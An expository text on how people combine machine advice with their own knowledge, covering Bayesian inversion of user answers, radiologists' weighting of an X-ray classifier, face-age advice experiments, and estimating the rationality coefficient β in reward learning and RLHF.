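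The method was meant to remove the machine's contribution, but the correlations suggest that it also removed agreement that people had reached by themselves. For the people who saw estimates, the correction lowered the correlation with the machine's probabilities from 0.46 to −0.017, which is practically zero. The users' private knowledge and the training data are both evidence about the same words, so they should agree to some extent. If the method had removed only the influence of the display, we would expect a correlation near 0.33, the figure for people who saw no estimates.

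This comparison is rough, because the two correlations come from different people. Division also stretches differences near the ends of the scale, which can weaken a correlation even if the method works perfectly. Overcorrection is still compatible with the lower test error. A machine that discards some real agreement loses confirmation of words it already rates highly, which may do little harm. It also gains a lot from words like "recommend" that it had underrated.

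The size of the training set probably matters as well. Wu and colleagues, who found that practitioners gained nothing on average from editing a model's word list, also simulated such edits with different amounts of data. The edits helped with 500 training examples, made no clear difference with 1,000 and did harm with 5,000. These thresholds may differ for a probabilistic model, which can weigh a user's answer against the data, because the simulated users added and deleted words outright. Still, 500 reviews is a favourable setting for almost any advice about words, and a correction that helps there may help less when there is plenty of data.

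### What the division takes for granted

The method rests on four assumptions:

- The machine knows exactly what the user saw.
- The answer contains no random error.
- The user's private knowledge is independent of the training data, given the true value of the parameter.
- The user combines that knowledge with the display by Bayes' theorem.

The slider study came close to meeting the first of these, because the researchers chose the display, which was one number per word. Without a record of what users were shown, the inversion becomes much more speculative. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to recover people's own tastes from a table of ratings that a recommender system had already influenced, without knowing what it had recommended to whom. They write that this is impossible without strong modelling assumptions, because any rating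 could equally reflect the user's own taste or the system's influence.

They therefore assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, that users follow its suggestions with a fixed probability, and that its influence is too small to outweigh their real preferences. Under these assumptions, the recommender exaggerates each shared pattern of taste, such as a tendency for the same people to like several science-fiction films, by an amount that depends on the pattern's strength. With their feedback parameter at 0.5, a pattern of strength 1 would appear in the ratings as 2, while one of strength 0.2 would appear as 0.204. A formula can reverse this exaggeration, but only if real recommenders and users behave as assumed. A log of what each user saw would make several of these assumptions unnecessary.

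Inverting Bayes' theorem does not reveal random error in an answer. A user who means to leave "recommend" at 0.16 but lets the slider slip to 0.26 appears to have evidence of nearly 2 to 1 that the word is relevant. For yes-or-no questions, every answer strictly between 0 and 1 yields a valid likelihood ratio if the displayed probability is also in that range, so a single such answer can never show that the user model is misspecified. With normal distributions, some answers are impossible under the model. For example, a user who saw a variance of 1 and reported a variance of 2 would need private knowledge with a negative precision.

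Users and data can agree under the assumption that private knowledge is independent, but only because both reflect the truth. The assumption fails if a user has already read some of the training reviews. Suppose a user has read all of them and privately reached the same estimate as the machine, 2 with a variance of 1. On seeing the display, the user takes it for a second opinion and reports 2 with a variance of 1/2. The machine divides out its display, recovers 2 with a variance of 1, and adds it as new evidence. This counts the reviews twice, because dividing out the display does not remove what the user learned from reading them.

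A bias that users share with the training data has a similar effect, because it remains after the division and looks like independent agreement. *JABER* (2026), a study of quality control for labels from people and AI systems, warns that methods that assume independence may count such agreement as strong evidence of correctness.

Repeated questions cause another failure of independence. After the first round of the example with normal distributions, the machine displays 1 with a variance of 1/2, which already includes the user's private estimate of 0. A user who remembers this will report the same figures again, and division will correctly yield nothing new. A user who forgets will combine the display with the private 0 a second time and report 2/3 with a variance of 1/3. Division then recovers the same private knowledge, 0 with a variance of 1. The machine has removed its training data from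 the answer, but it will count the user's knowledge twice unless it accounts for having already used that knowledge.

The assumption of Bayesian updating carries the most weight, and Daee and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not be rational in this way and may anchor on the displayed value. Suppose people add only a fraction λ of the display's log-odds to their private log-odds, where λ = 1 is the Bayesian case. The machine still subtracts the whole display, so it recovers

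private log-odds − (1 − λ) × displayed log-odds

λ is 0 for a user who ignores the display. If that user is 90% sure that a word is relevant, the method converts the answer into evidence of 11 to 1 against relevance when the machine displayed 0.99, and 36 to 1 in favour when it displayed 0.20. At λ = 0.5, half of the display remains in the recovered knowledge with its sign reversed. This would cancel some of the genuine agreement between people and the data, and could explain why the correlation fell to zero instead of 0.33.

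## Whether people weigh machine advice as the model assumes

Subtracting the whole display from a user's answer is right only if λ, the weight the user gives to the displayed log-odds, is 1. Daee and colleagues assumed this value without measuring it. Economists have since run experiments that record each person's opinion both with and without machine advice. On average, people move towards the advice less than Bayes' theorem requires, but the shortfall depends on what they already thought, so a single value of λ may not describe it.

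### Grether's rule

Most of this work uses a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. It keeps the form of Bayes' theorem in log-odds but gives each source its own weight:

log-odds with advice = b × log(likelihood ratio of the advice) + d × log-odds without advice

A Bayesian has b = d = 1. If b is below 1, the person reacts too little to the advice, and if d is below 1, the person gives too little weight to their earlier opinion. When the machine's estimate starts from even odds, λ is the same as b, with d fixed at 1.

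Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that an X-ray shows a certain condition, and a classifier supplies evidence of 4 to 1 in favour. A Bayesian would raise the estimate to 50%, but a doctor with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 would raise it only to 30%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights for professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

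### Radiologists and an X-ray classifier

The experiment involved 227 radiologists and 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The experiment randomly varied whether they also saw a classifier's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They then used a slider to estimate the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The classifier had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. The radiologists knew this and had studied fifty examples of its output before they began.

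Most conditions of this kind have no definitive test, so the researchers compared answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

By this standard the classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought their answers 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The advice made radiologists more accurate when the classifier gave a condition a very low probability, and made them less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the scale. Clinical history, which the classifier lacked, reduced radiologists' errors by 4%.

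The harm is the strongest evidence against the assumption that users are Bayesian. Someone who understands how reliable a source is and how it relates to their own evidence cannot expect to do worse by consulting it, because they could always keep their original answer.

To estimate b and d, the researchers needed two readings of the same X-ray by the same person. Thirty-three radiologists read X-rays from sixty patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read X-rays from fifty patients, first without the classifier and then with it. The two-week gap seems to have worked, since answers moved towards the classifier's probability when it was on the screen but not when the radiologist had seen it only in an earlier session.

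Even so, a radiologist may read the same image slightly differently the second time, which would distort the estimated weights. The researchers corrected for this by using other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray, which reflect the same evidence but not the first radiologist's momentary errors.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists give the classifier's evidence less than a third of the weight they give their own. They call this automation neglect. The opposite, giving the machine's evidence more weight than one's own, is automation bias.

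Underweighting alone can't explain why advice did harm, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. The researchers therefore also tested whether radiologists treat the classifier's opinion as independent of their own, even though both are based on the same image.

This mistake can move an answer in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, the radiologist sees a shadow that suggests a 60% chance of it, and the classifier gives a figure of 30%. Someone who treats the classifier's figure as independent evidence becomes more confident, because 30% is well above 10%. But the classifier's figure also reflects that shadow, and most images with such a shadow might get a figure above 30%. In that case, the 30% figure is a reason to become less confident.

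The researchers estimate that radiologists who neglected the shared evidence would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the classifier's advice did increase the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, by 0.042. If radiologists had underweighted the advice but not neglected the shared evidence, the gap would have shrunk by 0.060.

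The estimate of b depends on this second finding. If the researchers instead assume that radiologists correctly allow for the shared evidence, b is 0.53 and d is 1.02. That version fits the data much worse, but it shows that estimating a single "weight on the machine" from the answers requires an assumption about how people think the two sources are related.

The weights also differ between people, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the classifier's help. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly or reason correctly from mistaken beliefs about the classifier. Training might correct mistaken beliefs, but until it does, subtracting the classifier's full log-odds from the radiologist's answer will misjudge what the radiologist knew, whichever explanation is right.

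### When people and machines share evidence

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate how much damage it does to ignore shared evidence. Their model has many independent clues about some quantity. The person averages the clues they have, and the machine averages its own. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person then combines the two averages as if there were no overlap.

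Let A be the precision of the machine's average, and let T be A plus the precisions of the prior and of the person's own average. The average squared error of the person's final estimate is

1/T + 2 × overlap × A / T²

The first term is the error if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. In the table, the prior has a precision of 1, each clue has a precision of 0.1, and the person has ten clues. Two-thirds of the machine's clues are among those ten.

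| Machine's clues | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2 shared) | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 |
| 9 (6 shared) | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 |
| 12 (8 shared) | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 |

A weak machine makes the person's judgment slightly worse, because it adds one new clue but leads the person to count two old ones twice. A somewhat stronger machine helps. Once the machine is stronger than the person, it may do better alone. Amin and colleagues prove that advice helps in this model when the overlap is below one half, however weak the machine is. Above one half, the machine must reach a minimum strength to help, and that minimum rises with the overlap.

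The same model shows that a low weight on machine advice need not be a mistake. In the first row, the lowest error anyone could achieve with the two averages is 0.491. A person achieves it by giving the machine's evidence 0.38 of the weight it would deserve if it were independent, and their own evidence 0.92. The radiologists' weights of 0.26 and 0.88 are not far from these. The main evidence that radiologists make mistakes is therefore the harm that advice did them, and the low value of b is much weaker evidence.

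When a user's private knowledge overlaps with the training data and the user allows for this, their answer counts each clue once. Inverting Bayes' theorem to divide out the display then recovers only what the user added to it, which the machine can combine with its data without counting anything twice. For such a user, the method doesn't need the private knowledge to be independent of the training data.

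A user who neglects the overlap counts the shared clues twice. Division removes only one copy, as with the user who had already read the training reviews. In the first row of the table, the machine would then have the same error as the user, 0.510. Avoiding this would require knowing how much the user's evidence overlaps with the machine's, which can be learned only from cases where the true answer is available.

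### Advice that contradicts a firm opinion

Grether's rule has a more basic weakness. It assumes that advice multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the person thought beforehand. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this in a simpler task with far more data. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", the way in which the true state of the world leads to the advice.)

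Their 377 participants looked at photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave the advice "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Each participant judged 160 faces, which gave 60,252 usable pairs of answers. The assistant was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it.

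Kovach and colleagues found three patterns:

- When the advice confirmed a firm opinion, people hardly moved. Those who already gave at least 90% to "over 21" changed their answer by less than one percentage point on average when the assistant agreed.
- When the advice contradicted a firm opinion, people moved a long way. Those who gave at most 10% went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after "More likely Over 21".
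- People who leaned only slightly against the advice moved less. Those between 40% and 50% rose by about 8 points.

Bayes' theorem predicts nearly the reverse. The assistant said "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so its advice has a likelihood ratio of 2.75. That should move someone who put the chance of "over 21" at 2.5% to only 6.6%, and someone who put it at 45% to 69%. To match the observed averages, the first person would have to treat the advice as having a likelihood ratio of 18, and the second a ratio of 1.4.

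The researchers fitted a version of Grether's rule with an extra term for a general pull towards "over 21", and compared it with two alternatives. The contraction rule moves every opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical belief for that advice. After "over 21", the fitted contraction rule moves people 30% of the way towards a belief of 85%. Weighted inertial updating changes only opinions that disagree with the advice, moving them part of the way (56% in the fitted version) to 50%, the nearest belief that agrees with it.

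| | Starting at 2.5% | Starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average after "over 21" | 32% | about 53% |
| Bayes' theorem | 7% | 69% |
| Grether's rule, fitted | 10% | 62% |
| Contraction rule, fitted | 27% | 57% |
| Weighted inertial updating, fitted | 29% | 48% |

Grether's rule fits worse than the other two because it works on odds rather than probabilities. Near 0 or 1, even a large change in the odds moves the probability only a little, so the rule predicts small revisions where people made their largest. On answers held back from the fitting, its average squared error was 0.0402, against 0.0336 for the other two.

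The averages hide large differences between people. Participants left 79% of their answers unchanged, so an average shift of 29 points combines many unchanged answers with some very large revisions. When the researchers fitted the three rules to each participant separately, Grether's rule fit best for 38% of them, a larger share than either rival. It fails to describe the average, but it may be adequate for a sizeable minority.

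These participants received a verdict without a probability, while users in the slider study saw a number. Half of the participants learned how accurate the assistant was and how often it gave each verdict, and their revisions followed the same pattern as the others'. Kovach and colleagues also reexamined the radiologists' data, where the advice was a number. When the classifier was fairly confident, radiologists also revised their estimates more if it contradicted a firm opinion than if they were undecided. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive.

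Some participants may have held their opinions less firmly than it appeared. The median participant gave a first answer in four seconds, and advice that contradicted that answer may have prompted a second look at the face. Participants who revised their answers would then have been correcting a hasty judgment as well as responding to the advice.

Whatever the cause, this pattern makes the inversion err in opposite directions. Suppose the machine had only the final answers and divided their odds by 2.75. From the first group's final average of 31.8%, it would infer a private opinion of 14%, when people had said 2.5%. From the second group's 53%, it would infer 29%, when they had said about 45%. It would therefore understate the first group's disagreement with the assistant and overstate the second group's, and no single value of λ would correct both errors.

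### An inversion that allows for partial weight and noise

A single weight is still better than assuming that λ is 1 when it is clearly lower. The following extension of the method is an illustration, not a published result. Let x be the log-odds of the user's private evidence, m the displayed log-odds and e a random reporting error. The user's answer, in log-odds, is

answer = x + λm + e

As before, plain division subtracts too much, by (1 − λ)m. If λ is 0.5 and the display is 0.89, m is 2.09 in log-odds, so the excess is 1.05 and the method understates the evidence in favour by a factor of about 2.8. With λ at 0.26, the radiologists' estimate, the factor would be 4.7.

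The value 0.5 is only an example. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 240 people revised their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' theorem required, with an estimate of 0.52. But those people were revising their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy after seeing it succeed or fail, rather than combining its answer with their own knowledge.

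If the machine knows λ, it can subtract λm and recover x + e. It still has to allow for e. Assume that private evidence varies around zero with variance v, that the error varies around zero with variance s², and that both follow normal distributions. The best estimate of the private evidence is then

[v / (v + s²)] × (answer − λm)

The fraction in front is 1 when there is no noise and falls towards 0 as the noise grows. A stricter model, in which private evidence averages +v/2 for relevant words and −v/2 for irrelevant ones, gives the same formula for the strength of the evidence.

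The effect on three words from the slider study is considerable. The last three columns show the inferred likelihood ratio in favour of relevance.

| Word | Display | Average answer | Plain division | λ = 0.5, no noise | λ = 0.5, s² = v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 15 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| disappointed | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

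Plain division implied that people who were 96% sure about "disappointed" had evidence against it. If users gave the display only half weight, the same answer is modest evidence for "disappointed", which is much easier to believe. The evidence for "recommend" becomes weaker, because users who gave the low display half weight needed less evidence of their own to reach their answer.

More noise pulls every ratio towards 1, where the answer gives the machine no information. For "best", the ratio falls from 3.2 to 2.5 when s² is a quarter of v, to 1.8 when they are equal and to 1.3 when s² is four times v. A constant s² is a simplification. Small slips of a slider matter most near 0 or 1, so a better model would make the noise larger for extreme answers and shrink them more.

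### Measuring the weight

The machine cannot learn λ from ordinary use. If answers tend to be high where displays are high, users may be following the display, or they may already have had the same information as the machine. In the formula, raising λ a little has the same effect on an answer as giving the user slightly more private evidence in the display's direction.

Randomising the display separates the two explanations. Suppose a designer shows 0.80 to half the users, chosen at random, and 0.90 to the rest. Private knowledge about the word should be the same in both groups on average. In log-odds, the displays differ by 0.81, so if the average answers differ by 0.41, λ is about 0.5.

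The slider study allows a rough version of this calculation because some participants saw no estimates. For "heavy", showing an estimate of 0.20 lowered the average answer from 0.52 to 0.36, a drop of 0.66 in log-odds. A Bayesian user's answer would drop by 1.39, so λ = 0.47. λ is probably lower for words in general, since "heavy" is one of the ten words on which the groups differed most clearly.

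If answers vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, estimating λ to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 690 answers per group when one group sees a machine estimate of 0.80 and the other sees 0.90. Showing 0.20 and 0.80 instead reduces this to about 60 per group, but at least one of the displayed estimates must then badly misrepresent what the machine has learned. To avoid misleading users, a designer could train two models on different random halves of the data and choose at random which model's estimate to show. Both would be real estimates, and they would differ most when data are scarce.

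The results of Kovach and colleagues suggest estimating the weight separately for displays that agree with users, contradict them mildly and contradict them strongly. That requires independent evidence of what users thought beforehand, such as answers from people who saw no display. The noise is easier to measure, because if users see the same question and display again after they have forgotten their first answer, the variance of the difference between their two answers is 2s².

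A measured weight below 1 could mean that the user is neglecting useful advice, in which case subtracting the whole display overcorrects. It could also mean that the user is discounting the display because it repeats evidence they already have, in which case subtracting all of it is correct. A designer can choose between the two corrections by checking which one predicts better on cases where the truth is known.

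### The slider's starting position

In the slider study, the sliders started at the machine's estimate, so some users may have ignored the estimate as advice but stopped dragging too soon. This anchoring can produce the same answers as partial trust in the machine.

An anchored user who moves only half the distance, in log-odds, from the displayed starting point m to their own opinion x would answer 0.5x + 0.5m. A user who gives their private evidence full weight and the display half weight would answer x + 0.5m. Changing the display would move both answers by the same amount, so an experiment that randomises only the display would give λ = 0.5 in both cases.

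The two users nevertheless have different private opinions. If the display is 0.89 and the answer is 0.90, the private opinion is 0.76 for the user who half trusts the machine and 0.91 for the anchored user. Subtracting half of the display recovers the first user's opinion but leaves the second user's evidence at half its true strength.

A designer can separate trust in the machine from the effect of the slider's starting position by randomising that position independently of the number on the screen. If the starting position alone moves people's answers, at least some of the apparent trust in the machine comes from the slider. For first answers, Kovach and colleagues gave the slider no preset value, so participants had to choose a point themselves. Doing the same in the slider study would have ruled out this explanation, and users could still have seen the machine's estimate as a number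 beside each word.

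## How much one noisy choice should count

In the model of noisily rational choice, the rationality coefficient, β, sets how far a single choice should move the estimate. This allows for random mistakes, which inverting Bayes' theorem does not do on its own.

### One choice between two hypotheses

Suppose a developer thinks reply A is either better than reply B by 2 or worse by 2, and an annotator picks A. Under the choice formula, the annotator picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)) if A is better and 1/(1 + exp(2β)) if A is worse. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of exp(2β).

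At β = 1, the choice multiplies the odds that A is better by 7.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 88%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 55%. At β = 0, it leaves the odds unchanged, so the probability stays at 50%.

Ten annotators with β = 0.1 who all pick A provide as much evidence as one annotator with β = 1. But ten such annotators will rarely agree. If A is better by 2, each picks it only 55% of the time, so most of their votes cancel out. On average, it takes about 76 of them to provide as much evidence as one annotator with β = 1.

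### The pull on a reward model

A reward model has to score many replies at once, and training adjusts the scores a little at a time to reduce a loss. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−βd))

where d is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one. The slope of this loss (its gradient) shows how strongly the comparison pushes the two scores apart:

pull = β × (1 − P)

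P is the probability of the annotator's choice under the current scores. β multiplies the whole expression and also affects P.

| Current lead of the chosen reply (d) | Pull at β = 1 | Pull at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.038 |

A low β weakens a choice's pull on the scores most when the choice contradicts the current scores, as a misclick often does. When the scores already favor the chosen option by a wide margin, a low β makes the pull stronger. If the chosen option leads by 5, the formula with β = 1 already gives the choice a probability of 99%, so widening the gap improves the fit by almost nothing. With β = 0.1 the probability is only 62%, so the comparison keeps pulling the scores apart.

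For example, if two annotators both have β = 1 and one picks A while the other picks B, the best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is zero. If the one who picked B was in a hurry and has β = 0.25, the best-fitting difference is 1.7 in favour of A.

### Demonstrations, corrections and stop commands

To apply the choice formula beyond comparisons, Jeon and colleagues have the designer specify two things. The choice set contains everything the person could have done. The grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a push or a press of a button. The probability of a choice is then

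P(choice) = exp(β × reward of its behaviour) / sum of the same expression over all options

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on the screen | The paths themselves |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The paths themselves |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
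| Stop command | Press the button or do nothing | Staying still from now on, or finishing the planned path |

If standing still is worth either 2 more or 2 less than carrying on, and β is 1, a stop command shifts the odds between those two possibilities by a factor of 7.4, the same as the annotator's choice between two replies.

Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes that the answers are independent once we know the reward. The assumption fails if, for example, a person misunderstands the task and so gives both a bad demonstration and a bad correction.

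In a comparison, the choice set is on the screen. In the other cases the designer has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward. Researchers have modeled stop commands, for example, in several ways. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the person sees the whole planned path and picks a stopping point anywhere along it. For a path of ten steps, a person with β = 0 would let the robot finish one time in eleven under this model, but half the time under the two-option model. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback, simulates stopping without a choice set, by making the probability of a stop depend on how much reward the robot has already lost through poor moves.

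The formula also mishandles near-identical options. It treats each one as separate, so the more versions of an option there are, the more often it predicts that people will pick one of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives the example of eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91%, although a person might see only two real options and choose each half the time.

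The same thing can happen with demonstrations. Suppose a person can walk across a rug or around it, the two routes differ in value by 2, and β is 1. With one option for each route, walking around gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that the person prefers to avoid the rug. If the designer's choice set contains ten slightly different ways around, the same walk gives odds of only 1.7 to 1, because the formula now makes going around the more likely choice whichever route the person prefers. Walking across the rug would then give odds of 32 to 1 that the person prefers crossing it. Pitis describes a standard remedy, grouping similar options and modeling the choice of group separately from the choice within it.

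### Why choices alone cannot reveal β

The choice formula depends only on β times the difference in value between the two replies. An annotator with β = 1 who sees a difference of 2 picks the better reply 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with β = 0.1 who sees a difference of 20. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether an annotator is fairly reliable and sees a modest difference or is much noisier and sees a huge one.

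If all annotators share one β, collecting more comparisons cannot separate it from the scale of the reward. Halving β doubles the fitted scores and leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A developer who sets β to 1 for all annotators is therefore choosing a unit for the scores and makes no claim about how rational the annotators are.

That choice of unit can still affect the chatbot. In the standard method, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the ideal trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to

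probability under the earlier model × exp(score / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the earlier model. Take two replies that the earlier model was equally likely to give, with τ = 1. If their scores differ by 1, the trained model gives the better one 2.7 times as often. A developer who had assumed β = 0.5 instead of β = 1 would have fitted a difference of 2, and the trained model would give the better reply 7.4 times as often. Doubling τ as well would cancel the change.

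### What fixes the scale

One way to estimate β is to give people a task in which the designer already knows the reward. If two options differ by a known 2 points and a person picks the better one 73% of the time, the log-odds of a correct choice are 1.0, and dividing by the 2-point difference gives a β of 0.5. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If the person makes no mistakes, the estimate is infinite, and a single later error would rule out the true reward. A designer can prevent this by capping β or starting from a prior that makes extreme values unlikely.

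Payments can also determine the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers how a grid operator could learn what it costs households to shift their electricity use. Ordinary comparisons reveal only each household's cost multiplied by its β. The operator then attaches different payments to the options, and can estimate β itself from how the household responds to a known sum of money.

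For example, suppose a household agrees to run its washing machine at night 18% of the time without payment and 50% of the time when paid €2. The payment raises the log-odds from −1.5 to 0, so β is about 0.75 per euro, and the household would pay up to €2 to avoid running the machine at night.

Landolt and colleagues simplify their analysis by offering the same electricity schedule with two different payments, but this is a doubtful way to measure β in practice. Almost anyone offered €5 or €3 for the same schedule will take the €5, so the resulting β will be far too high for harder decisions, such as whether €2 is worth a noisy night.

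The remaining method compares annotators with one another. If two annotators judge the same pairs, and the log-odds of the first one's choices are always four times those of the second, the first has four times the β. This gives only relative values, since 1 and 0.25 fit as well as 4 and 1, but they are enough to decide whose vote should count for more. The method assumes that both annotators value the replies identically. If the second annotator has the same β as the first but cares a quarter as much about the differences between replies, their choices will look the same as if the second had a quarter of the β.

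### Testing a fitted β

Ghosal and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to test whether estimating β is worthwhile. Simulated people guided a robot across a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, with a different reward for landing on each colour. The vector of four rewards always had length 1, which fixed the scale. For each kind of feedback, the researchers collected 20 answers under known rewards, fitted β, and then tried to infer an unknown reward from five more answers.

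The experiments measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses by following the inferred reward. When people were much noisier than the default β = 1 implies, fitting β gave much lower regret than using the default and did about as well as knowing the true β. When people were less noisy than that, using the default did little harm.

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it:

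- If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes.
- The robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.
- If a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The third proposition is the most important. Suppose an annotator picks a reply whose true reward is 2 lower than the alternative's. A robot that assumes β = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 12% under the true reward, but one that assumes β = 3 gives it only 0.25%. In the example with two hypotheses, the second robot would treat the mistake as evidence of about 400 to 1 against the truth. The second proposition implies that this robot is also more certain of its wrong conclusion.

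The first proposition is too strong. Its proof relies on the person's choice being the best option under the true reward, but a different reward can explain that choice better. Suppose the true rewards are 0.6 for a red tile and 0.8 for a blue one, and the person correctly picks the better of two paths that differ only in one extra blue tile. For any positive β, rewards of 0 for red and 1 for blue make that choice more probable than the true rewards do. In comparisons, it is still true that a correct choice never favours a reward that reverses the order of the two options. This weaker claim is enough to explain why a low β is fairly harmless when people make few mistakes.

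#### People with systematic biases

The researchers then simulated people whose planning was biased. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias judged a path mainly by its most intense moment. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. For people with both myopia and the extremal bias, regret fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the fitted β, compared with 0.05 for a robot that knew the exact biases.

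Fitting β treats the mistakes caused by a bias as noise and makes the robot rely less on the person's choices, but it doesn't correct the bias. For this to work, a β learned on one task has to suit the next. The fitted value was almost the same for every reward function with myopia but varied much more with optimism, so a value from the calibration tasks was a poor estimate for the new task.

When people were extremely myopic, the robot could not identify the correct reward even with a stable β. The formula described their behaviour well, but almost every candidate reward explained it equally well.

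#### Seven real users

The user study had seven participants, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. For each function, the researchers fitted β to the participant's answers on the other four. They deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery, so demonstrations were harder to give than comparisons.

Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

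These results agree with the simulations, but the evidence is thin. The 35 trials came from only seven people, and the slippery controls created the kind of noise that a fitted β handles well. The researchers also told participants what to value during calibration, which is easy with coloured tiles but much harder if the task is to judge whether a chatbot's reply is tactful.

### When a low β is the safer mistake

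Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer who cannot estimate β accurately should err on the low side. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this with a newer method for learning from demonstrations. The paper simulates demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and tries all four values as the assumed β for each one. Slightly underestimating β appeared to work better than overestimating it.

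The advice holds only if something else fixes the scale of the reward, as the vector length of 1 did in the coloured grid. There, a lower β makes the robot more cautious. In ordinary RLHF, where the scores can grow freely, a lower β for everyone makes the scores larger. If the penalty τ stays the same, training then pushes the chatbot harder toward high-scoring answers.

Another condition is that only the robot's behaviour matters. In the grid experiments, underestimating β barely increased regret but made the inferred reward values less accurate. These errors are harmless if the robot only needs to find the best path, but they matter if someone uses the values to weigh a benefit against a drawback that the robot did not learn from the same feedback.

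A low β can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β at 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop commands and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three overrated the demonstrations and underrated the comparisons, so it asked poor questions. It learned the reward much better when it used the correct values to choose questions.

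The best kind of feedback can change even when all kinds have the same β. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β. A demonstration is a choice among many paths, most of which may reveal little about the reward. Careful people avoid these uninformative paths, but noisy people often pick them. In a comparison, the robot can offer just two informative paths, so comparisons are more useful when people are noisy.

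### A separate β for each annotator

Large preference datasets contain answers from people who differ in expertise and attention. PRISM, for example, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Giving each annotator a separate β lets careful annotators' answers count for more and helps a developer decide whom to ask. For a close pair of replies, the information in one answer is proportional to β², so an answer from an annotator with twice the β provides about four times as much information.

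Many raters judge too few pairs for a reliable individual estimate. *PEBS* (2026) therefore uses partial pooling, which moves each rater's calibration towards the group average, moving it further when the rater has given less data. Suppose β varies between raters around an average of 1 with a variance of 0.25, and one rater's answers give an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.75. That estimate gets a weight of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or one quarter, so the pooled estimate is 1.25.

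Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a single β per annotator may still be too simple, because the same person can be reliable on some questions and not on others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate β from annotator information such as age, and learn that relationship together with the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language-model judge to set β according to the replies themselves.

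Learning β and the reward together brings back the problem of scale. Liu, Lu and Sun solve it by assuming that part of the formula for β is known and nonzero. This assumption is a mathematical convention, not a measurement, so the resulting values still don't show how rational anyone is in absolute terms.

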